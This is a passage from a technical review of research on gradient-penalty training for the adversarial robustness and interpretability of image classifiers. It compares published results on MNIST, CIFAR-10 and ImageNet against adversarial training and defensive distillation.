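Ross and Doshi-Velez used three collections of small greyscale images: the MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They trained the same small network architecture on each collection. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units.

They trained four versions of this network per dataset. The first had no defence, and the second had the gradient penalty, in the form of double backpropagation. The third used one-step adversarial training, with FGSM shifting each pixel by 0.3. The fourth used defensive distillation with a constant of 50. In this method, one network learns the labels, and another of the same design learns to reproduce its probabilities.

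Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks with a range of penalty strengths and kept the one that did best on transferred FGSM examples, provided it stayed at least 97% as accurate on ordinary images. This condition excludes networks that are robust only because they barely respond to their input. Results at excessive strengths suggest such networks, since accuracy was the same with and without an attack. Choosing the strength this way also gives the penalty an advantage over adversarial training on transferred examples, because Ross and Doshi-Velez describe only one strength of adversarial training.

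The first attack was FGSM. The second was its targeted version, which takes a step that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, usually the next digit up, such as 4 for an image of a 3. An attacker can also repeat this step many times. The third, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), changes one or two pixels at a time. It picks the pixels that most raise the target label's probability and lower those of the other labels, and stops when the network predicts the target label or the changes reach a limit.

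For the two gradient-sign attacks, Ross and Doshi-Velez made a set of adversarial examples against each of the four networks and tested all four on every set. This tested the networks against both white-box and transfer attacks.

The penalty made each training batch take slightly more than twice as long. Adversarial training took about three times as long, and distillation doubles the work because it trains two networks.

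### Transferred examples and white-box attacks

On all three datasets, the penalised network strongly resisted FGSM examples made for the other networks. The adversarially trained network sometimes did slightly better for shifts of up to 0.3, the size used in its training, but the penalised network generally did better for larger shifts. Results for the targeted attack were much the same.

The penalty protected less well against white-box attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable" to them. Ross interpreted the same curves more favourably in a 2018 master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, which reworks the paper as a chapter. In that reading, the penalised network's accuracy falls more slowly than the undefended network's as the attack grows, but faster than the adversarially trained network's.

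Examples made for the penalised network also fooled all the other networks about equally well. Ross and Doshi-Velez thought the penalty might therefore be useful for building attacks. The finding also weakens their main result, because an attacker can penalise the gradient of a substitute network too and so overcome the resistance to transferred examples. On SVHN, a network trained with both the penalty and adversarial training did best against white-box attacks and ordinary transfer attacks, but no network withstood examples transferred from a penalised one.

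*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) found the same pattern with a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, using PGD with a limit of 8/255. A gradient-penalised network correctly labelled 75.0% of the examples made for an undefended network but only 11.2% of those made for itself, the same score the undefended network got under white-box attack. The undefended network correctly labelled only 27.8% of the examples made for the gradient-penalised network, compared with 61.6% of those made for a PGD-trained network.

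On MNIST the penalty gave substantial protection from white-box attack. With a perturbation limit of 32/255 (about 0.125) and ten PGD steps, accuracy was 44.8% for the undefended network, 90.0% for the penalised one and 98.3% for one trained on PGD examples. This ordering supports Ross's later reading. The gain was smaller on a different measure. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label, and divided the size of that change by the size of the image. The average on MNIST was 20.7% for an undefended network and 23.4% for one with Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty.

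### Why the distilled networks looked robust

On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled network's gradients had vanished, so FGSM could not alter the images and the resulting examples fooled no network.

Suppose that during training, after the division by 50, the true digit's score is 3 higher than that of its only serious rival. This gives the true digit a probability of about 95%. Removing the division after training increases the lead to 150 and reduces the rival's probability to about 10⁻⁶⁵. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the rival's probability as zero and the true digit's as one. The loss gradient weights each score's gradient by the difference between the network's probability and the label. These differences are now all zero, so the loss gradient is zero too and has no signs for FGSM to use.

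The targeted attack avoids the problem by using the loss for a wrong label. If the image shows a 3 and the target is 4, the network gives 3 a probability of 1 and 4 a probability of 0, while the target label has these reversed. The gradient of the loss is then the score gradient for 3 minus the score gradient for 4, and distillation has made both larger. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that, of the four networks, the distilled one had by far the largest gradients for labels it had not predicted. It was as vulnerable to the targeted attack as the others.

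Carlini and Wagner had already defeated the method on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). With a constant of 100, they found that the absolute values of a network's ten scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation. The original JSMA attack succeeded on 0.45% of images against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security.

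*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) shows that a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. As the distillation constant rose from 1 to 100, JSMA succeeded less often, but the average distance to the adversarial examples found by a stronger attack had almost no correlation with the constant (−0.05). Ross and Doshi-Velez tested their penalty with JSMA and gradient-sign attacks, which were weak by later standards, so the same doubt applies to their results.

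Some evidence suggests that the penalty does not mask gradients the way distillation does. Ross argues that penalised gradients are small but still informative, so following them far enough produces examples that fool every network, while following masked gradients produces examples that fool none. The transfer results fit this account. When gradients are masked, adversarial examples made on another network tend to work better than white-box attacks, but against the penalised network they worked worse. Masking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the networks' robustness, though this result does not show how well they would have withstood a stronger white-box attack.

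### The human study

Robust accuracy counts any prediction other than the original label as a failure, even if the attack has turned a 3 into something that people also read as an 8. Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that JSMA and the repeated targeted attack often changed digits in this way when used against the penalised networks, and ran a pilot study to check. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often misclassify adversarial CIFAR-10 images too, so accuracy against the original label can understate how closely a network matches human judgement.

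Eleven people each saw 30 images, one for every combination of ten original digits and three networks (undefended, distilled and penalised). The images were MNIST digits altered by JSMA or SVHN digits altered by the repeated targeted attack. Each image was chosen at random from 45 candidates, made by altering the first five test images of a digit towards each of the other nine digits. The attacked network gave the target label in every case.

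The participants did not know the original label. They wrote down the two most plausible answers that a reasonable classifier might give, in order, or "N/A" if no digit seemed plausible. Ross and Doshi-Velez counted a person as fooled if the first answer was the attacker's target. They counted the network's error as reasonable if the person gave the target as either answer or wrote "N/A".

| Measure | Undefended network | Distilled network | Penalised network |
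|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person fooled | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: error reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: person fooled | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: error reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The penalised network has the highest figure in every row. The difference in unreasonable errors between the penalised and undefended networks was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN).

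The percentages are consistent with only about 50 to 60 answers per network and dataset. For example, 16.4% is 9 out of 55, and 2.0% is 1 out of 50. On SVHN, 46.3% and 40.0% match 25 out of 54 and 24 out of 60, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference in how often people were fooled on MNIST looks more solid, although each person gave several answers.

Another problem is that the scoring counts an error as reasonable when the image is unrecognisable, so the 81.5% may include images that the attack ruined and nobody could read as the target. The size of the changes may also have differed between networks, because JSMA keeps changing pixels until the label flips, and a network with smaller gradients generally needs larger changes. Larger changes alone would not produce a convincing 8, but they could account for part of the difference.

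The participants also judged different networks from those in the accuracy tests. For the human-subject study, Ross and Doshi-Velez used a variant of the penalty and trained for only four passes through the data, compared with more than sixty on MNIST in the main experiments. They report that the shorter training made the undefended networks more robust, which would probably have narrowed the differences between networks.

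Afterwards the participants compared full grids of MNIST examples from the three networks and wrote comments. All described clear differences between the penalised network's images and the rest. They called many of the penalised network's images "actually fairly convincing" and wrote that the other two networks seemed to be fooled by "spurious noise". Few saw any difference between the undefended and distilled networks.

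As a pilot, the study gives modest support to the idea that fooling a penalised digit classifier requires changes that are meaningful to people. It did not test whether people understood the classifier better, for instance by having them predict its answers or find its faults.

### The gradient maps, and what caused what

The evidence about the maps is weaker. Ross and Doshi-Velez printed gradient maps from each kind of network and judged them by eye. They found the penalised networks' maps smoother and more sensible, and said they "cannot make any quantitative claims".

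Ross and Doshi-Velez's maps show the gradient of the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the network's probabilities, rather than the gradient of the training loss. When a network is confident, this gradient is close to that of the winning score minus the average score, so it does not fade as confidence grows. Adding the same function to every score also leaves it unchanged. These properties make it a better map than a single score's gradient. But the variant penalty from the human study shrinks this same gradient, so one of the two penalised networks shown was trained directly on the map that readers were judging.

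Ross and Doshi-Velez came closest to testing the relationship between interpretability and robustness when they varied the strength of the penalty on SVHN. They report that the maps tended to be more interpretable when accuracy under FGSM was higher. But the penalty affected both the maps and the attacks, so this pattern does not show that either property caused the other.

Later researchers disagree about what the experiment shows. Räuker and colleagues cite it as evidence that interpretable networks are more robust. Noack and colleagues treat the gradient penalty as a way of making networks robust, with clearer maps as a consequence, and say the effect of interpretability on robustness is still unknown. The second reading is more natural because the penalty never directly rewards a clear map.

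Ross also reports a case in which greater robustness did not come with one kind of interpretability, sparser gradient maps. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient tended to protect better against FGSM shifts of two brightness levels out of 255 than penalising the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ1 penalty often pushes most values to zero, which should produce a sparse map with a few important pixels, but the maps were not significantly sparser than those of the ℓ2-penalised networks. Ross suggests that sparsity over pixels may not be a fully achievable or desirable goal for complex images.

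### The comparison with adversarial training

Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that adversarial training made networks robust in a different way from the penalty, one "not associated with greater interpretability". Judging by eye, they found the adversarially trained networks' maps only slightly clearer than an ordinary network's. But they did not show participants adversarial examples made for those networks, and they acknowledged that a larger study would have to include such examples. Ross repeats both the conclusion and the call for a larger study.

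Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues later found otherwise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), they reported that networks trained on PGD examples have gradient maps that follow the edges of objects, and that these networks' adversarial examples often look like members of another class. The results may differ because Ross and Doshi-Velez trained on one-step FGSM examples.

Tsipras and colleagues also relied on pictures. Two years later, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust networks matching human perception still rested mostly on visualisations, and that no one had yet done an in-depth study with human subjects.

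In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of animals using either an ordinary 50-layer network or one of three adversarially trained versions, within the same limits on ℓ2 distance. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. Changes designed against the ordinary network barely affected their answers. At the largest distance, 30, changes designed against a network trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3 made people choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the changes aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

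Adversarial training can therefore produce the effect that Ross and Doshi-Velez credited to the gradient penalty, and on far more complex images. But the effect did not keep growing with the strength of training. Gaziv and colleagues measured how often changes of a given size led people away from the original category, and the network trained with a limit of 3 produced more persuasive changes than those trained with limits of 1 and 10.

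## Later tests of gradient penalties on larger networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised networks that had two convolutional layers and took small greyscale images as input. From 2018, other researchers tried similar penalties with deeper networks and colour photographs. Most of these penalties limit the gradient's size without specifying what it should look like, so the experiments mainly test whether small gradients make a network robust. Few of the researchers measured interpretability.

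### Penalising every class score

Jakubovitz and Giryes, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), penalised the gradients of all the class scores instead of the loss gradient. They trained each network in the ordinary way first and added the penalty in a second phase, which gave better accuracy than using it from the start. Their justification is a first-order estimate of the distance *d* to the nearest decision boundary:

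$$d\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\min_{k\neq c}\,[f_c(x)-f_k(x)]}{\sqrt2\,\|J(x)\|_F}$$

The numerator is the smallest margin between the correct class *c* and any other class. The Frobenius norm ‖*J*‖_F is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. The √2 appears because a margin's gradient is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, and the squared length of the difference between two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths.

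They tested small convolutional networks with DeepFool. The distances below are its average changes relative to the size of the image.

| Defence | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 20.7% | 88.8% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.0% | 22.4% | 88.9% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.3% | 23.4% | 88.6% | 1.43% |
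| Penalty on differences between score gradients | 98.6% | 29.0% | 88.9% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 34.2% | 89.2% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.0% | 36.3% | 88.5% | 6.03% |

In Jakubovitz and Giryes's experiments, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance to adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. It also did best against FGSM, but the loss-gradient penalty worked better against JSMA on MNIST. They did not test PGD or measure interpretability.

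Two of the comparisons deserve caution. Adversarial training hardly helped on CIFAR-10, probably because it used one-step examples. The second comparison is between the Jacobian penalty and Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty on differences between score gradients, which should behave much alike. With *K* classes, the squared differences over all ordered pairs add up to 2*K*‖*J*‖²_F minus twice the squared length of the sum of the gradients. A network can remove the subtracted term by subtracting the average score from every score, which changes no prediction. The two penalties then differ only by a constant factor, so the gap in the table may come from how strongly the researchers applied each one.

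### Estimating the Jacobian from one random direction

Computing the full penalty takes a backward pass for every class, which means 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues replaced them with a random estimate that needs only one. For a network with *C* scores, it works as follows:

1. For each image, draw *C* random numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by their overall length. The result is a random direction *v* of length 1.
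2. Use these numbers as weights to combine the *C* scores into a single number, *v*·*f*(*x*).
3. Backpropagate that number to the pixels. This gives one gradient, which is the same weighted combination of the Jacobian's rows.
4. Square the gradient's length and multiply by *C*.
5. Average over the images in the training batch, and differentiate the result with respect to the weights.

The estimate is right on average because a random direction favours no class. Each squared weight averages 1/*C*, and the products of different weights average zero:

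$$\|J(x)\|_F^2\;=\;C\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|vJ(x)\|_2^2\big]$$

For example, suppose a network has two scores whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4. The squared Frobenius norm is 9 + 16 = 25. The squared length of the random combination averages 9/2 + 16/2 = 12.5, and multiplying by 2 recovers 25.

An estimate of the penalty from a single draw can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues proved that the estimate's variance, divided by its squared mean, is at most 2(*C* − 1)/(*C* + 2). With ten classes, this bound is 1.5, so the typical error for one image can exceed 100%. Averaging over 100 images with similar Jacobian norms reduces the error to about 12%. On MNIST, training with one draw per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty.

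The estimated penalty cut the average Jacobian norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1 and left accuracy at about 99%. On CIFAR-10 it cut the norm of a small convolutional network from 115 to 4, while accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Hoffman and colleagues attacked these networks with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, and plotted the results without tabulating them. On MNIST the penalty alone did better than adversarial training, but the adversarial training used FGSM shifts of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD attack could shift pixels by up to 32/255, or about 0.125.

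They also reported preliminary results from single training runs of an 18-layer network on ImageNet. The penalty improved resistance to both attacks but not to random noise. They did not compare these results with an adversarially trained network, and they did not measure interpretability on any dataset.

### Bounds for individual images

Finlay and Oberman tried to predict from the gradient at an image how far an attacker would have to go. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability of the correct class minus that of its closest rival, so that the label is correct while *m* is positive. Their simpler bound divides *m* by its steepest slope anywhere. The other uses the slope at the image itself and allows for curvature. No change of size up to ε can flip the label if

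$$\frac{m(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_q}\;\ge\;\varepsilon$$

Here ω(ε) is the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes at any image for changes of size ε. If the margin is 0.6, the gradient's dual norm is 10 and ω is 0.2 at ε = 0.03, the left side is 0.04, which is above ε, so the image is safe. If ω is 0.4 instead, the left side is 0.02, which is below ε, and the image is no longer guaranteed to be safe, even though its gradient is the same.

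This bound would be a guarantee if anyone could compute ω. Finlay and Oberman estimated ω by sampling, and the resulting bounds sometimes failed. For one penalised CIFAR-10 network, the bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% for changes of 8/255, but their attacks produced 58.7%. For ℓ∞ attacks, the simpler bound could not rule out an error on any image.

### ImageNet in 33 hours

Finlay and Oberman's two-point estimate of the penalty treats the gradient's length as a slope:

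$$\|g\|_2^2\;\approx\;\left(\frac{L(x+hd,y)-L(x,y)}{h}\right)^2,\qquad d=\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Finlay and Oberman set *h* to 0.01. If the loss is 0.50 at the image and 0.53 at the second point, the slope is 3 and the squared norm is about 9. On networks sized for CIFAR-10, this method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. The estimate also depends on how the loss curves between the two points, so they argue that penalising it discourages curvature as well. To penalise the ℓ1 norm, they replace *d* with the signs of the gradient, scaled to length 1. The second point is then the image after a very small FGSM step.

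They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients. For each image they counted the most successful attack. The penalties in this table are on the squared ℓ1 norm, with strength λ.

| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
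| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training. It required much less computation, but adversarial training at 2/255 was more accurate than the stronger penalty in all three tests. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained network was ahead by almost 13 percentage points.

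For ImageNet, they trained a 50-layer network with a squared ℓ2 penalty on four consumer graphics cards. This took about 33 hours, compared with 20 for ordinary training. They counted a label as correct if it was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. By this lenient standard, the stronger penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.1% to 89.7% and raised it under attack at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, accuracy with this penalty was only 4.1%. They did not compare these results with adversarial training, which would have taken them too long on ImageNet. They did not examine interpretability.

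### A penalty that nearly matched adversarial training

By 2024 most researchers regarded gradient penalties as much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found a much smaller gap. They used a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on full-size ImageNet photographs, and minimised

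$$0.8\,L(x,y)\;+\;1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty is therefore 1.5 times the rise in loss that the first-order rule predicts for an attack of 4/255. The researchers computed it by double backpropagation, on unaltered images only.

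They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Three-step adversarial training at 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At 4/255 the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy from 51.6% to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points. The gap between the penalty and adversarial training grew with the size of the attack, although it stayed below ten points up to 32/255 in a separate test with 100-step PGD. The small gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look more competitive than it is, because the researchers did not adversarially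 train a network at those smaller limits.

The networks' gradients help explain the remaining gap. On unaltered images, the average ℓ2 norm of the gradient was 0.31 for both robust networks, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Moving an image in the direction of an attack increased the penalised network's gradient and curvature more than the adversarially trained network's. Training on unaltered images had made the penalised network's gradients as small as the adversarially trained network's at those images, but not at nearby ones.

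This experiment also shows that the penalty differs from one-step adversarial training, although the two match for very small attacks. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same transformer on FGSM examples at 4/255, it became robust only to FGSM. At one point it correctly labelled 52% of images under FGSM but fewer than 10% under PGD. This did not happen to the network trained with the penalty.

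On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and attacks of 8/255, the penalty achieved 39.6% robust accuracy, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. The penalised network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 77.7% compared with 69.8%. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar dependence on attack size. Its regulariser, which takes no derivative with respect to the input, matches PGD training against small ℓ2 attacks but is weaker against larger ones.

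### What the penalties cost

The studies that measured training time allow a rough comparison. Each figure is a multiple of the ordinary training time in the same study.

| Study and dataset | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, MNIST | 1.3 | Not reported |
| Hoffman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | About 2 | Not reported |
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 5.9 (seven steps) |
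| Finlay and Oberman, ImageNet | 1.7 | Not run |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ImageNet | 2.5 | 3.9 (three steps) |

How much compute the penalty saves over adversarial training depends mostly on the number of attack steps, since each step needs another forward and backward pass. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes for ordinary training, five for their penalty and eight for three-step adversarial training. Their measured times follow these counts closely. By the same count, adversarial training with a single attack step would need four passes, fewer than the penalty.

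### Why smooth activation functions mattered

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success mainly to the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. The common ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU, which the Swin Transformer uses, and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually.

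To isolate this difference, they replaced the ReLUs in a 50-layer convolutional network with GELUs or SiLUs and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version on ImageNet with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training, and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation function | Penalty: unaltered accuracy | Penalty: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: unaltered accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
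|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU added 23 points to the penalised network's robust accuracy but only one point to the adversarially trained network's. This is probably because training with the gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and its derivative doesn't reflect these jumps. Training can therefore lower the gradient even when a slightly different image, or slightly different weights, would switch on a unit and make the gradient large again.

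Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU, which Finlay and Oberman's networks also used. Their penalty used the slope between two points, which can reflect a jump in the gradient between those points, and this may have helped. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that performance collapsed, even in smooth networks, with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from the training procedure.

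Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends, as measured by its largest second derivative. Across three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy peaked when this value was between 4 and 10, so smoother functions were not always better. Standard SiLU has a value of only 0.5 by their formula. They did not test gradient penalties, so the best range for those may be different.

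### What the gradients looked like

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradients of both robust networks resembled the photographs, while the ordinary network's looked like noise. To quantify this, they measured edge strength at each pixel, meaning how sharply brightness changes there, and correlated its logarithm with that of the gradient map. The correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary network and +0.56 for both robust networks, so the ordinary network tended to be more sensitive in flat regions and the robust ones along edges.

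This is a limited measure of interpretability. An edge detector would score perfectly without revealing anything about the network, and the researchers note that their measure includes the edges of irrelevant objects. The measure also doesn't distinguish the penalised network from the adversarially trained one, although the adversarially trained network was more robust.

The maps did differ in one way. The adversarially trained network's gradients had more values very close to zero, almost entirely in the green channel, even though the other network was directly penalised for the ℓ1 norm of its gradients. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a partial theory of such sparsity. They prove that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a close relative of adversarial training favours accurate classifiers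 with a small average ℓ1 gradient norm. The proof applies in a limit where the data and the network grow while the attack shrinks to zero. It connects adversarial training with the ℓ1 penalty but does not explain why the transformer's gradients were sparser under adversarial training than under the penalty.

To test whether image-like gradients could themselves cause robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another transformer without penalising gradient size. They rewarded it when the gradient of a likely class's score pointed in the same direction as the map of edge strengths. The network achieved 76.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the figure for adversarial training. The researchers regard this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

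Of these experiments, this one supports the claim most directly, but another explanation is possible. Although the reward ignores the gradient's length, training may still have shortened it, and the researchers' tables of gradient size omit this network. The target is also the same for every class. If every class's gradient points in the same direction, the differences between them can become small, and those differences determine how easily an attacker can change the label. Almost any shared target might then help, whether or not it looked meaningful. Training with the edges of a different photograph would test this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

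Two variants of the method failed. In the first, training could not align the loss gradient with the edges at all. The second aligned the saliency map, which records the size of each pixel's gradient but not its sign. This produced maps that resembled the images, but the signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. A person could not have detected this weakness by looking at the map.

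### Penalising the sensitivity of internal activations

In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) unusually measured both robustness and several aspects of interpretability. They suspected that resistance to random noise does more to make networks interpretable than resistance to attacks. Their method creates five randomly altered copies of each training image, all at the same ℓ2 distance from the original, and measures how much each neuron's activation changes. The penalty is the average change per neuron in each layer, divided by that distance and summed over layers.

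They compared it with Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty and with seven-step adversarial training on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For explanation maps, they used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. They scored the maps for stability under small changes, sparseness and faithfulness (whether the pixels that a map marks as important affect the prediction).

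| Network and training | Unaltered accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Faithfulness estimate | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10, ordinary | 97% | 0% | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| PreResNet10, activation penalty | 90% | 49% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| PreResNet10, Jacobian penalty | 90% | 47% | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| PreResNet10, adversarial training | 79% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 96% | 2% | −0.18 | 0.64 |
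| VGG19, activation penalty | 93% | 13% | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| VGG19, Jacobian penalty | 93% | 15% | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| VGG19, adversarial training | 94% | 42% | −0.22 | 0.69 |

Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust networks are more interpretable than ordinary ones. Their PreResNet10 scores support this, but for VGG19, adversarial training produced by far the most robust network and the least faithful maps, slightly less faithful than the ordinary network's. All three methods made the maps more stable on both networks, but smoothness alone would also do that. The paper does not state how large AutoAttack's changes to the inputs were, so its robust accuracies are hard to compare with those of other studies.

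Their two penalised PreResNet10 networks come closest to testing whether better explanations bring robustness. The networks were equally accurate on unaltered images, and one had three times the other's faithfulness score, but their robust accuracies differed by only two points. This is a single pair of networks, and the researchers did not design it as a controlled comparison. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that reducing gradient size reliably improves robustness but leaves it uncertain whether a clearer map contributes separately. A proper test would match networks for gradient size, both at the images and around them, and vary only how well people could use the maps to predict or correct the network's answers. None of these studies included human participants.

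## Experiments that train gradient maps to look meaningful

Unlike most gradient penalties, a few training methods reward a network when its gradient map matches a chosen picture. These methods test more directly whether more interpretable networks are more robust, because researchers can change the picture and keep the rest of the training the same. The evidence they provide depends on where the pictures come from.

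### Interpretation Regularization

Noack and colleagues call their method Interpretation Regularization (IR). It needs a target map *I*(*x*) for every training image, and it minimises

$$L(x,y)\;-\;\lambda_d\cos\big(\nabla_x f_y(x),\,I(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda_m\,\big\|\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\|_2$$

Here *f*ᵧ is the score of the correct class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target have the same pattern, whatever their sizes, and 0 when they are unrelated. The second term therefore rewards matching the target's pattern, and the third keeps the gradient small.

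Neither added term guarantees robustness, because both act on a single score. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function to every score can change each score's gradient without changing any prediction, so a network could in principle satisfy both terms and remain as easy to fool as before.

Noack and colleagues took their target maps from a network they had adversarially trained with ℓ2-limited PGD. They cleaned the maps with SmoothGrad, which here averaged the gradients of 50 noisy copies of an image so that speckles that differed between copies mostly cancelled. They then set every value within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero, which left only the strongest values. On a handwritten 3, some of the remaining negative values mark places where extra ink would turn the digit into a 6.

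They compared these targets with the robust network's gradient maps without SmoothGrad, an ordinary network's gradient maps with and without SmoothGrad, and the robust network's SmoothGrad maps with the pixels scrambled. They also trained networks with Jacobian regularisation, which shrinks the gradients of all the scores and uses no target.

The table shows their results for a large network on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack. For all rows except the first two, they chose settings that gave accuracy near 85% on unaltered images.

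| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training (source of the robust maps) | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| IR, robust network's SmoothGrad maps | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| IR, robust network's plain maps | 85.39% | 39.93% | 8.20% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| IR, scrambled robust SmoothGrad maps | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
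| IR, ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| IR, ordinary network's plain maps | 81.43% | 16.69% | 0.40% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, training with the robust network's SmoothGrad maps as targets gave robust accuracy 14 percentage points higher than Jacobian regularisation. It was also 17 points higher than training with scrambled versions of the same maps, so the content of the target clearly mattered. But unscrambled maps from an ordinary network did no better than scrambled ones, even after SmoothGrad had reduced their noise.

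The comparison slightly favours the robust maps because Noack and colleagues tuned the penalty strengths on the robust network's plain maps, then reused them for every other kind of target. Separate tuning might have helped the controls, though probably not by 17 points.

### Scrambling the maps by degrees

On MNIST, Noack and colleagues varied the target more gradually. They moved a share of the pixels in each robust SmoothGrad map to random positions, raising the share from 10% to 100% in ten steps. This keeps the map's values but scrambles their arrangement. At each step they trained three networks with identical settings and attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.2.

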